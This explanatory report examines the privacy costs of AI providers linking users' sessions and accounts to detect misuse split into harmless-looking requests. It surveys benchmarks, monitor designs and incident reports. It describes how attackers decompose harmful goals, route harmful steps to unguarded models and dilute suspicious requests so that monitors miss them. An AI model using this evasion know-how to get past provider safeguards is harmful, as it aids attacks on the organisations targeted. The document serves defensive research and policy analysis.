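# Privacy costs of monitoring AI users across sessions and accounts to detect misuse split into harmless-looking requests

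## Why some misuse can be seen only across sessions

AI providers, the companies that run large language models and sell access to them, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They check users' requests for signs of fraud, cyberattacks, weapons development and other misuse, usually with automated checks that examine one request or one conversation at a time. Some people evade these checks by splitting a harmful project into pieces that each look harmless. A provider can then recognise the project only by keeping users' records and reading them together, and nearly all of those records come from people who have done nothing wrong.

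Suppose a freight company does its invoicing with a commercial software package. On Monday somebody asks an AI model which known weaknesses affect the version the company runs. On Thursday, in a new conversation, the same person asks how remote-access connections to an office network work and which security tools can detect an unusual one. The company's system administrator might ask both questions because she has to patch the software and wants to know whether her alarms would go off. An intruder preparing a break-in would ask the same two questions and, if careful, use the same words. The company is fictional, but the pattern follows an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

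Each of the two conversations is a *session*, meaning one continuous conversation or one continuous run of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools). The intruder's plan is *decomposed misuse*, pursuing a harmful goal through several requests that would each be acceptable alone. A *single-request check*, an automated safety check that examines only the current request, will pass his question on Monday and again on Thursday. To detect the plan, the provider has to use *linking*, which is treating the two records as belonging to one person, organisation or operation. A *cross-session monitor* is an automated system that reads records from several sessions or accounts together.

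The provider can link Thursday's requests to Monday's conversation only if that conversation still exists. The *retention period* is how long a provider stores prompts (what the user sends) and responses before deleting them. OpenAI's developer documentation gives a default of up to 30 days for the logs it keeps to detect abuse. Approved business customers can obtain *zero data retention* (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. If the freight company has ZDR, Monday's text is gone by Thursday. This protects the administrator's privacy, but it also prevents the provider from linking the requests of an intruder who has stolen her login.

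Both OpenAI and Anthropic now hold that checking interactions one by one is not enough for their most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the safety systems that had until then worked under zero data retention evaluate each interaction individually, while some serious risks appear only across several. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also argues for storing data long enough to correlate it across time and accounts, and says that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect otherwise. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions another pattern besides decomposed misuse, in which attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through.

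### Why a better single-request check does not settle the matter

A better check on individual requests can catch blunt ones. If the intruder asks outright for help breaking into the freight company, the provider can refuse him without knowing his history. But honest and dishonest people also send some identical requests, and a check that uses only the text must treat those alike. It can block both the administrator and the intruder, or allow both. More training data or a larger model will not change this, because the two people differ in what else they asked and what they do with the answers.

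In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 1,000 honest people ask the Monday question, 1,000 honest people ask the Thursday question, and five intruders ask both. A provider that refuses the Monday question turns away 1,000 honest people to stop five intruders. If the provider could link sessions, it could look for users who asked both questions. If the two questions were unrelated among honest users, about ten of those users would ask both (1% of 1%), leaving a group of about fifteen people, a third of them intruders. This large gain comes from information that neither question provides alone.

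But the two questions do go together for anyone who works in security. If 200 administrators ask both, the group grows to 205, including the five intruders. Linking still raises the intruders' share from 0.5% to 2.4%, but most of the people it picks out are administrators doing their work. How much a monitor gains therefore depends on how often honest people ask the same combination of questions, which a provider has to measure.

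Linking sessions also reveals only part of what distinguishes the administrator from the intruder. The provider may never record activity on the machines where the administrator installs a patch or the intruder breaks in. It can, however, consider the rest of the user's history, which may also count in the user's favour. A month of questions about backup schedules and staff laptops makes an innocent explanation for the Monday and Thursday requests much more likely. OpenAI also presents context as a way to tell legitimate activity from misuse.

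### Where the idea comes from

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) described the attack, which they called "mosaic prompts". A user asks for several ordinary program functions in independent conversations, then assembles them into ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's data until the victim pays. They argued that no filter on individual outputs can rule this out without severely restricting the model's usefulness. In the same paper, they proposed that providers treat the attack as a computer security problem, since that field uses access controls and user monitoring to manage problems it cannot solve.

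Two papers formalized the idea in the summer of 2024. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an attacker who has access to several AI models. At each turn, the attacker chooses a model and a prompt based on everything obtained so far, and succeeds when an output meets a harmful specification. The natural strategy is to send the hard but harmless parts to a frontier model (one of the most capable) and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that does not refuse. With one such pair, success at writing deliberately vulnerable code rose from about 3% at best to 43%.

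In this kind of attack, the frontier model never produces anything malicious, so its provider's records may contain no harmful request. The harmful step happens on another model, perhaps one running on the attacker's own computer. A cross-session monitor therefore has to infer the user's purpose from a pattern of harmless requests, which is more likely to misjudge a person than relying on a plainly criminal request.

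Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, approached the problem through information theory. They call requests with both harmless and harmful uses "dual-intent", and they measure what an attacker learns from the answers. If *p* is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the exchange, and *q* the confidence afterwards, then in their definition

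leakage = *q* × log(*q* / *p*).

Because of the factor *q* in front, the amount leaked also depends on the final level of knowledge. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first leaks a hundred times as much.

They use this to derive how much usefulness is lost when a filter has no memory. Such a filter can only cap the leakage of each answer separately, and the caps add up over several conversations (with a further term if the answers depend on one another). Suppose a provider wants to guarantee that ten questions together leak no more than one worst-case answer would. Each answer then gets a tenth of the allowance. In the scheme that Glukhov and colleagues analyse, the provider returns the model's answer with a certain probability and a blank otherwise, so each question gets a real answer one time in ten. Honest users who ask those questions get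 a tenth of the usefulness. No provider would run this scheme, and a real service could be less strict, because the guarantee covers the worst case. The scheme still shows that a provider without memory has to withhold answers from everybody if it wants to be safe against splitting.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that detection requires "state", meaning a running memory of earlier requests. Even a classifier trained on examples of the attack had difficulty judging single prompts. The paper's alternative examines each user's queries together, which assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's queries to that person, even across sessions. This assumption is technically unremarkable, but it creates most of the privacy cost.

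### What a cross-session monitor has to do

The work divides into seven steps, and each touches personal information in its own way.

| Step | In the freight company example | Personal information it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | The provider records both questions and the replies | Everything the user typed, pasted or uploaded |
| Store | It keeps the records until the retention period ends | The same text, for as long as it exists |
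| Link | It treats Monday's and Thursday's sessions as one person's | Account and user identifiers, or resemblances between texts |
| Score | Software rates how suspicious the requests are, singly or together | A new item about the user: a measure of suspicion |
| Flag | Software marks the account when the score passes a threshold | A suspicion, perhaps mistaken, attached to an account |
| Review | A person reads the marked sessions | The text itself, now known to another human being |
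| Act | The provider warns the user, closes the account or alerts the employer | The user's access and reputation |

A *flag* is an automated judgement that a record or account may involve misuse. In *human review*, a person, who may work for the provider or for the business customer, reads the flagged content. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent requests or accounts that a monitor flags, and it determines how many honest administrators reach flagging and human review.

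Providers' own documents show that most of these steps are in ordinary use. OpenAI says its abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs, so a score can be stored with the text. To link requests, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, relies on user information that its business customers send with each request. It can distinguish one employee from another only if the employer sends something that identifies them. According to its documentation, authorised Microsoft employees may review flagged prompts from secured workstations, with a manager's approval, and then confirm or correct the automated classification.

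A monitor can score requests before linking them, and it does not always need a user's name to link them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for attackers who spread their work over many accounts. An ordinary check first gives each incoming request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then converts the request and its conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content lie close together. It adds the embedding to the nearest group of earlier records, or starts a new group if none is close enough. The system stores the most suspicious records in each group. When the new request scores high alone, or when several moderate scores in its group add up past a threshold, a language model receives the request with the most relevant earlier ones and decides whether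 they form one attack.

In the freight company example, this design could connect Monday's requests with Thursday's even if the intruder had used a different account each day. It could also group the administrator with strangers who happened to ask similar things. Brown and colleagues report negligible extra delay for about 99% of traffic, because the compute-heavy last stage runs rarely. But the software still scores, embeds and compares every user's requests, including those of users whose records never reach the last stage.

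The seven steps also don't all have to happen at the provider. With *customer-held storage*, the monitored records sit in infrastructure that the business customer controls. A *safety signal* is a short alert that gives the type or severity of suspected misuse without the underlying text. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing combines the two. Automated systems go through related interactions, and OpenAI's staff receive only the signal. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can keep the records in the customer's own cloud account and send flags to the customer's staff for review. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it reached public beta in November 2026. The two companies' newer designs are more alike than their earlier approaches. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*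 reported that they described the same problem but disagreed about the remedy, since Anthropic had by then made 30-day retention a condition of using its strongest models.

### Who bears the cost

A provider collects, stores, links and scores the activity of everyone who uses a monitored service, but it flags, reviews and acts against only the few whom its software singles out. It cannot easily limit the earlier steps to suspects, because it has none when the first requests arrive. If an intruder asks a question on Monday that looks suspicious only after further requests on Thursday, the provider must already have stored the same question from everyone else who asked it.

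The records a provider keeps also reveal more together than separately. Glukhov and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that privacy researchers had already encountered this problem. Removing names from a dataset failed to protect the people in it, because a few harmless facts together could identify one of them. Linking sessions to expose the intruder's plan also exposes the administrator, who may have asked the same model about a medical test and a job offer in the same week.

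The burden is also uneven, because ZDR and the designs that build on it are for eligible business customers. Axios notes that OpenAI's ZDR controls do not apply to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic was already retaining conversations on its consumer plans before it changed the terms for businesses in June 2026. A bank can negotiate over where its records are stored and who holds the encryption keys. For personal subscribers, the provider has already decided to collect and store the records, and the open questions are how long it keeps them, how widely it links them and who may read them.

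A monitor is thus a chain of separate decisions, and someone can accept one and reject the next. They could accept storing sessions but not linking them, linking them within an account but not across accounts, or flagging them but not letting the provider's employees read the text. Anyone who designs or judges such a system has to decide which of the seven steps are worth the loss of privacy, for whom, and under what limits.

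## Testing whether linked histories catch more misuse

The case for cross-session monitoring usually rests on three claims: that some attacks span several sessions, that linking those sessions detects the attacks, and that a provider must therefore keep everyone's records for a set time, such as 30 days. Accounts of real attacks can establish the first claim, but a controlled comparison is needed to measure how often a monitor would catch such attacks and how many innocent people it would flag. Justifying a retention period would also require comparing detection with longer and shorter histories. The published evidence is good on the attacks, mixed on detection and almost absent on retention.

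### Attacks that span sessions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators built software around Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's Claude model that writes and runs programs. The software split each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software tracked the whole attack, gathered results from multiple sessions and could resume a campaign after a break. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

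Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. Its investigators reconstructed the phases of the attack, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. They estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. A provider can learn much about tempo and volume from the number and timing of requests, without reading their text.

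Anthropic did not disclose how many accounts the group used, how the company linked them or how old the earliest records were. "Sustained" activity could describe one busy account or one long session. The case shows an attack spread over sessions, but it does not establish that linking led to the initial detection.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them, labelled GTG-10007, targeted roughly fifty organisations in fields such as education, energy, healthcare and finance, as well as government agencies in several regions. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, worked on several tasks in parallel using shared tools. They saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that they could continue the campaign in each new session.

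In one workflow, the operators searched network and security appliances for unknown flaws. Legitimate security researchers do this too, and a single session might look no different. But in a separate workflow, Anthropic observed the same operators trying to exploit those appliances at several government organisations. Combining the records made the purpose of the research clear, much as Thursday's question changes the meaning of Monday's in the freight company example. In describing the case, Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention, how many accounts were involved, how it linked them or how far back it had to look.

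Two smaller cases in the same report are more relevant to the weakness of single-request checks. An Iranian operator used free accounts in 16 single-person organisations to develop malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards were less consistent after the operator split the work into smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing guidance software for rockets and missiles also split its work across sessions, so that no single session revealed the full purpose. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

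Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical misuse. They are strong evidence that people split misuse into harmless-looking requests, including in serious operations, but they can't show what share of all misuse takes this form.

The harm also depends on how much attackers gain by splitting their requests. Brown and colleagues measured this in their 2025 benchmark. They define *uplift* as the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with help from a strong, guarded model, minus the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone:

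uplift = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak).

The main test consists of fifty multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. It includes only questions that safety-trained models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and on which several strong models without such refusals agreed. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly because it refused almost all of them. When a weak model broke the questions into harmless-looking parts and assembled GPT-5's replies, the score rose to as much as 50.6%, while the weak model alone did little better than guessing. The gains on cybersecurity questions were smaller. Choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than building a weapon, so the scores measure access to knowledge more than the ability to cause harm.

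### Whether linking detects them

The benchmark's other quantity, *detectability*, is how well a defender can recognise the misuse from the attacker's requests. Brown and colleagues report it as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on single prompts from split-up questions, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack.

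The per-user monitor scores how suspicious each of a user's prompts is, across all conversations, and saves up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the saved prompts together, starting with the most suspicious, and judges whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the system refuses the user's later requests.

Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests and found that the benefit of memory depended heavily on which model read the saved prompts. Adding memory raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model.

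Even at 0.86, an innocent user would look more suspicious than an attacker in about one comparison out of seven. The test was harder than real traffic in one respect, because the harmless prompts also came from questions about hazardous subjects, so the simulated innocent users were more like the freight company's administrator than an ordinary customer. But every classifier's false-positive rate rose considerably when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's history. That condition is realistic, since an intruder with a stolen login, for example, adds a few requests to months of somebody else's ordinary work. Brown and colleagues conclude that split-up attacks can still often get past a monitor with memory.

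This design keeps much less text than a full history would, but it keeps a file on every user. An honest person's file consists of the thirty requests that look worst out of context.

Memory made a larger difference in a benchmark from October 2026. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, used 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations between a user and an AI agent, with a language model simulating the agent and its tools. In the harmful ones, the user divides a goal into three to thirteen requests. The researchers compared how many harmful conversations each monitor caught while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78%, and one that saw the whole conversation up to that point caught 96%. (A 10% false-positive rate would be far too high for a live service, where nearly everybody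 is innocent.)

Each of these records is a single conversation, so the result supports memory within a session but provides little evidence about linking sessions. A provider can check a whole conversation while it is running and delete the text when it ends, so some of the benefit that people attribute to long histories may be available with much less loss of privacy.

The same experiment measured timing. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each harmful conversation from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that completed the goal, then checked whether the monitor's first flag fell inside it. At the same 10% limit, the monitor that saw the full conversation flagged 17% of cases in time, compared with 33% for the one that saw a single message. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. When the researchers gave the monitor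 the full conversation but told it to judge only the agent's latest action, it caught 94% of harmful conversations and flagged 43% in time. A monitor with memory can thus correctly flag someone before they have done anything harmful, which is useful for prevention but hard to justify to a person whose account it has wrongly flagged.

More history did not help with every threat. The benchmark also covers prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions for the agent in an email or a web page. On these attacks, the single-message monitor had an AUC of 0.92. The monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation scored 0.52, close to guessing, while the one that judged the agent's action using the same history scored 0.985. The instructions a provider gives its monitor can therefore matter more than how much text the monitor receives.

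*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), a benchmark that the company Intrinsec AI released in April, provides a direct comparison across sessions. It contains 54 synthetic scenarios, most with about 20 to 40 sessions. Each concerns a business's AI agent with written rules, such as a customer-support agent that must not share credentials. Of the scenarios, 26 are attacks, 14 are ordinary work and 14 are innocent but resemble attacks, for instance because a long series of routine approvals ends with one more request for approval.

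Azarafrooz gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 three different views of these records: one session at a time, the full history, or 50 messages that a program had selected as the most unusual. The benchmark reports how many innocent scenarios each monitor flagged but sets no false-positive limit. In its original version, every attack includes at least one session that looks wrong by itself. In the harder version, the attack sessions have more innocuous wording, and in 12 of the 26 attacks the model flags none of the sessions when it reads them one at a time.

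| What the monitor reads | Attacks caught, original version (of 26) | Attacks caught, harder version (of 26) | Ordinary scenarios flagged (of 14) | Attack-like innocent scenarios flagged (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full history | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

In the original version, the monitor without memory, which judged each session separately, caught every attack, so linking sessions wasn't needed to catch them. Linking mainly reduced false alarms. The monitor without memory flagged 12 of the 28 innocent scenarios, compared with seven for the monitor given the full history and three for the one given selected messages. Part of the reason is that one suspicious session was enough to flag a scenario, so judging 20 sessions separately gave the monitor 20 chances to make a mistake. But the result also fits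 the idea that a user's other work can explain a request that looks bad alone.

The best test of linking is the twelve attacks that could not be detected from any single session. The monitor with the full history caught five of them, and the one with 50 selected messages caught six. Linking therefore helped, but each monitor still missed about half of these attacks.

The full history was also the worse of the two linked views in both versions. It never took up more than 15% of the text the model could read at once, yet the model still missed attacks among the harmless material. This weakens the assumption that storing more text improves detection. The selection program still has to process every message before discarding most of them, so it could reduce how much text is stored but not how much is collected.

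These numbers are imprecise because they come from only 26 attacks. At the 95% confidence level, detecting 19 of 26 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 54% to 86%, and detecting 14 of 26 with a rate of about 36% to 71%. Azarafrooz advises readers to treat every figure as directional, and notes that all the models came from one company and that nobody had tuned the models' instructions.

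Anthropic's real cases could in principle settle what simulations cannot, but they mostly show linked records being used to trace how far an operation extended after it had been found. For example, Anthropic traced an automated fake-news business in Bangladesh to one person with 29 accounts. The first lead sometimes came from outside. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, tipped Anthropic off to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI tipped it off to one in Kenya. In other cases, Anthropic's own detection systems or investigations found the activity.

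Linking a suspect's records is much less intrusive than linking everyone's records to find suspects. Both require the provider to have already stored the records, but an investigation that starts from a lead leaves most customers' sessions unlinked and unread. The published cases are good evidence that linking helps investigators, but weaker evidence for continuously linking all users' records, because Anthropic's reports on the cases don't give a false-positive rate or compare the results with what unlinked checks would have found.

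Even a well-founded investigation takes in a lot of innocent activity. When Anthropic investigated a Russian group that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, it linked nine accounts, eight of which the group had used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic could not have known this without examining the activity on those accounts, and freelance work usually includes clients' material.

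### Whether detection needs a given retention period

Even if linking worked perfectly, a provider would not know whether to keep records for a day, a month or a year, because that depends on how much time passes between the requests it has to connect.

None of the three benchmarks varies the length of time a history covers. Brown and colleagues measure a history in requests and Azarafrooz mostly in sessions, while Pramod and colleagues stay within one conversation. Their results cannot be converted into days, because a person might take a year to send 400 requests, whereas the espionage group of 2025 sent several per second at its peak.

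The real cases show how long operations lasted, but not how long a provider must keep records to notice them. According to Anthropic, one hacker ran a campaign against European political organisations for a month using stolen access keys. A monitor might have recognised it from any two days of activity. The drone developers opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the weapons project in mid-May, so records from the months before it may not have helped to detect it.

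Once a provider has flagged an account, it can preserve that account's history and let all other accounts' records expire on schedule. The ten-day investigation of the espionage campaign therefore does not mean that a provider needs ten days of everybody's records. A better guide to how long it needs them would be the age of the oldest record that investigators needed and had not already preserved in this way. Anthropic did not publish that figure for the espionage campaign or for the operation against fifty organisations.

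A provider could use records it already holds to test whether longer histories catch more misuse. It could run its monitor on confirmed cases mixed with ordinary traffic, first with the full stored history and then with only the last 14 days, seven days and one day, keeping the false-positive rate constant. If detection stopped improving after seven days, storing records for the rest of a 30-day period would expose customers' data without catching more attackers. If detection was still improving at 30 days, the provider would have its first good argument for keeping records longer. Without such a comparison, outsiders can't tell whether 30 days is too long or too short.

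## Choosing what to link: conversations, accounts, organisations or people

The designer of a monitor has to choose whether a 30-day history covers one person's conversations, a whole company's, or those of everybody who asked similar questions. Linking conversations more widely catches misuse that narrower linking misses, but it requires more data about who people are and produces conclusions about them that no single record contains.

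| What the provider links | Data that can make the link | Misuse it can reveal | What the provider newly learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in one session | The conversation's own identifier | A plan spread over one conversation | The apparent purpose of that conversation |
| Sessions in one account | Login, or an identifier that an app developer sends | A plan spread over days or weeks | One user's interests and habits over time |
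| Accounts in one organisation's workspace | Membership, billing, project keys | A plan spread over several colleagues' logins | Who works on what, and with whom |
| Accounts that seem to share an owner | Payment card, device, network address, timing, similar text | An operation that uses many accounts | That apparently separate users are one person |
| Accounts at different companies | Tips, identity documents, linked cloud accounts | A plan that uses several companies' models | Which other services a person uses |

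### Sessions, accounts and workspaces

A monitor can link requests within a session without knowing who the user is, because the requests are already in the same conversation. The results of Pramod and colleagues suggest that this can also bring much of the benefit. The session is a weaker limit for agents, because one run can last for days and include as many files and messages as a month of ordinary chat.

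An account lasts longer than a session but does not always correspond to one person. A family may share a login, and a consultant may have one for each client. If the intruder at the freight company steals the administrator's login, his requests appear in her account history and make her look like a suspect.

Linking across a workspace would let a monitor connect Monday's question, asked under one employee's stolen login, with Thursday's question, asked under another employee's. It does little against people who set up their own organisations, such as the Iranian operator Anthropic described, who had 16 single-person organisations. It also exposes things that no single employee's account would show. For example, questions from legal, finance and engineering, read together, could reveal an unannounced merger. In Private Safety Processing, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives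 only a safety signal, so the employer may learn more about an employee's requests than OpenAI does.

Providers can also sanction a whole organisation. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. If an organisation repeatedly exceeds a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. A few users can therefore make everyone else in the organisation lose access, which gives the organisation a reason to help the provider tell its users apart.

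### Pseudonyms that stay the same

Many people use a model through another company's app, so the model's provider sees one customer account with perhaps thousands of people behind it. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers of such apps send a safety identifier, a string unique to each user, with each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises them to make it by hashing the user's name or email address. A hash function always turns the same input into the same random-looking string, and nobody can simply run it backwards. For visitors who have not logged in, the developer can send a session identifier.

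The hash hides the administrator's email address from OpenAI, but OpenAI can still tell that Monday's and Thursday's requests came from the same person. This is intended, as OpenAI calls the identifiers "a stable way to trace activity back to an individual end user". A history builds up under a pseudonym that never changes, just as it would under a name, and the pseudonym can still count as personal data under European law. If the administrator pastes in a letter with her signature on the twelfth day, everything stored under that hash is then linked to her name.

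Hashing an email address is also fairly weak protection. Anyone who has a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. If two apps hash the same address with the same function, they send OpenAI the same string, so the company could in principle connect someone's use of a legal-advice app with their use of a fitness app. Developers can prevent both problems by adding a secret value of their own to the address before hashing it, but OpenAI's instructions ask only for the hash. A developer could also change every user's identifier once a month. This would shorten the history the provider can link, but it would let blocked users back in.

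The identifiers benefit innocent users by letting the provider act against one person instead of a whole organisation. OpenAI can delay one user's responses while it runs further checks, or block that user's identifier when it is highly confident of a violation. It currently applies such measures to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A mistaken block is hard to correct, because OpenAI says it cannot at present unblock an individual identifier.

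The same arrangement makes it risky for a developer to withhold identifiers to protect users' privacy. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from many apps to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *User tracking* warns that requests without an identifier reach the provider under a single identity for the whole customer account, so a block that one user triggers can cut off all the developer's users. OpenRouter forwards only a hashed identity, never the raw identifier.

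OpenAI also tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A developer who knows people only by their email addresses can't do this reliably, because a new address takes a minute to create. Phone numbers, payment cards and identity documents are harder to replace. In its general advice, OpenAI says developers should normally require users to log in, and that requiring a credit card or an ID card reduces the risk further. A scheme that hides users' names from the provider can therefore still lead the app to collect their identity documents.

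### Guessing which accounts share an owner

Providers can also look for undeclared links between accounts. Two accounts may share a payment card or device, connect from the same network address, be active at the same hours or send similar text. All of these have innocent explanations. Families share cards, students share a university's network, and people on the same training course ask the same questions on the same evening.

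Such coincidences add up because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. Among 100,000 accounts there are about five billion pairs, so a matching method that wrongly links one pair in a million would produce about 5,000 false links. The provider can reduce these errors by requiring several signals to agree, but then it has to collect several signals about everybody.

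Correct links can also do harm. An employee may keep a second account to separate questions about her health from her work. The provider removes that separation by linking the two accounts, even if the monitor finds nothing suspicious in either.

### Linking by content alone

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses no account data. It compares each new request with all users' earlier requests, which it stores as embeddings in one index. Unlike Brown and colleagues' monitor for distributed attacks, TwinGate decides from the embeddings alone.

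The system makes two embeddings of each request. The first represents its literal meaning. The second comes from a small language model that Sun and colleagues trained on harmful goals that other models had split into harmless-looking pieces. The training pulls the embeddings of pieces of the same goal close together, even when the pieces share no topic, and pushes the embeddings of harmless requests away from them.

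When a request arrives, TwinGate first checks whether its literal meaning nearly matches that of an earlier request. If so, the new request gets the same decision as the old one. This prevents common harmless questions from forming a suspicious-looking cluster of their own. If there is no near match, the system turns to the second embedding and calculates

*m* = max(*z* · *z*ⱼ),

where *z* is the new request's embedding, *z*ⱼ is that of an earlier request *j*, and the maximum runs over all stored requests. The product is larger the closer two embeddings lie. If *m* exceeds a set threshold, TwinGate blocks the request. One close match is enough. It then adds both embeddings and the decision to the index.

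The system blocked at least one piece of the split-up request for more than 76% of harmful goals that had not appeared in training, and it wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came on average between the second and third pieces, so an attacker usually got an answer or two. The error rate on a real service could be quite different, because language models wrote the split-up requests and most of the harmless requests came from public instruction datasets.

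This is better for privacy than linking by account in two respects. The index contains no names or account numbers, so nobody can use it by itself to look up everything the freight company's administrator asked in a month. A match also leads the system to refuse a request, whereas an account-level monitor would flag the person.

But an account-level monitor compares the administrator's questions only with her own, while TwinGate compares them with everyone's, including those of her employer's competitors. If somebody else asked the Monday question and she asks only the Thursday one, TwinGate may match the two and refuse to answer her. Her questions about backup schedules cannot count in her favour, because the system does not link them to her. The provider would struggle to explain the refusal to her, since it depends on another person's request.

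To test the monitor under hard conditions, Sun and colleagues assume that it has no account data. A real provider still has login and billing records, and could use the time of a request to find the account behind a match. Content-only linking protects privacy better if the provider keeps the index apart from those records and uses it only to refuse requests. If investigators may trace every match to an account, they can use the index to search all customers for suspects.

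Sun and colleagues concede that storing the embeddings indefinitely would violate privacy principles on long-term retention. They therefore tested smaller indexes, in which the system merged similar old entries and discarded those that had gone longest without a match. Detection still worked well when the index had room for a quarter of all requests, but it declined noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%. This is a rare measurement of how much data a monitor must keep, although it is expressed as a share of traffic rather than a number of days.

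### From detection to identity checks

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that when a service cannot link a misuser's accounts, a monitor that relies on the service's records of requests cannot stop split-up misuse without also hindering ordinary users. They name reliable identity linkage as one possible remedy and acknowledge that it reduces access and privacy. A provider that accepts the argument and wants better detection therefore has a reason to make new identities harder to get, including by checking users' identities.

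Bans add to that pressure, because a ban achieves little if the owner can open another account. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity before using its latest models through its developer interface. The consultancy Forrester suggested in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* that one reason was to tie each developer to a single client organisation.

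Anthropic now asks some Claude users for identification when they try to use certain capabilities, or during what it calls routine integrity checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical, unexpired passport, driving licence or national identity card, and the user may also have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about other uses.

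### Verified access for security work

The strictest checks apply to people who want fewer refusals in dangerous fields. For the lower tier of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, OpenAI requires an individual to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. The check includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Only the higher tier reduces refusals on OpenAI's strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra. That tier is open only to organisations, so an independent researcher can't apply even if she gives up her anonymity.

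Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and individuals can apply only for the lowest. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls. The programme requires data retention, except for organisations that already have an exemption. Daybreak approval likewise does not include zero data retention. A provider that verifies a freelance security researcher can therefore hold both her legal identity and a record of her most sensitive work, which may include unfixed weaknesses.

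Some applicants cannot get access however much they disclose. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and reviews top-tier applicants jointly with the US government. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and individuals lose access if their account security lapses.

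Mistakes are hard to contest. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. The company has admitted to a technical error in its verification process. It then removed access from the people affected and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

Anthropic leaves secure code review and the patching of known problems open to people without verification, so the freight company's administrator could probably ask her two questions without showing a passport. Lack of verification mainly limits people who analyse malware or test whether a weakness is exploitable, especially if they work alone.

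### Verified access for biology

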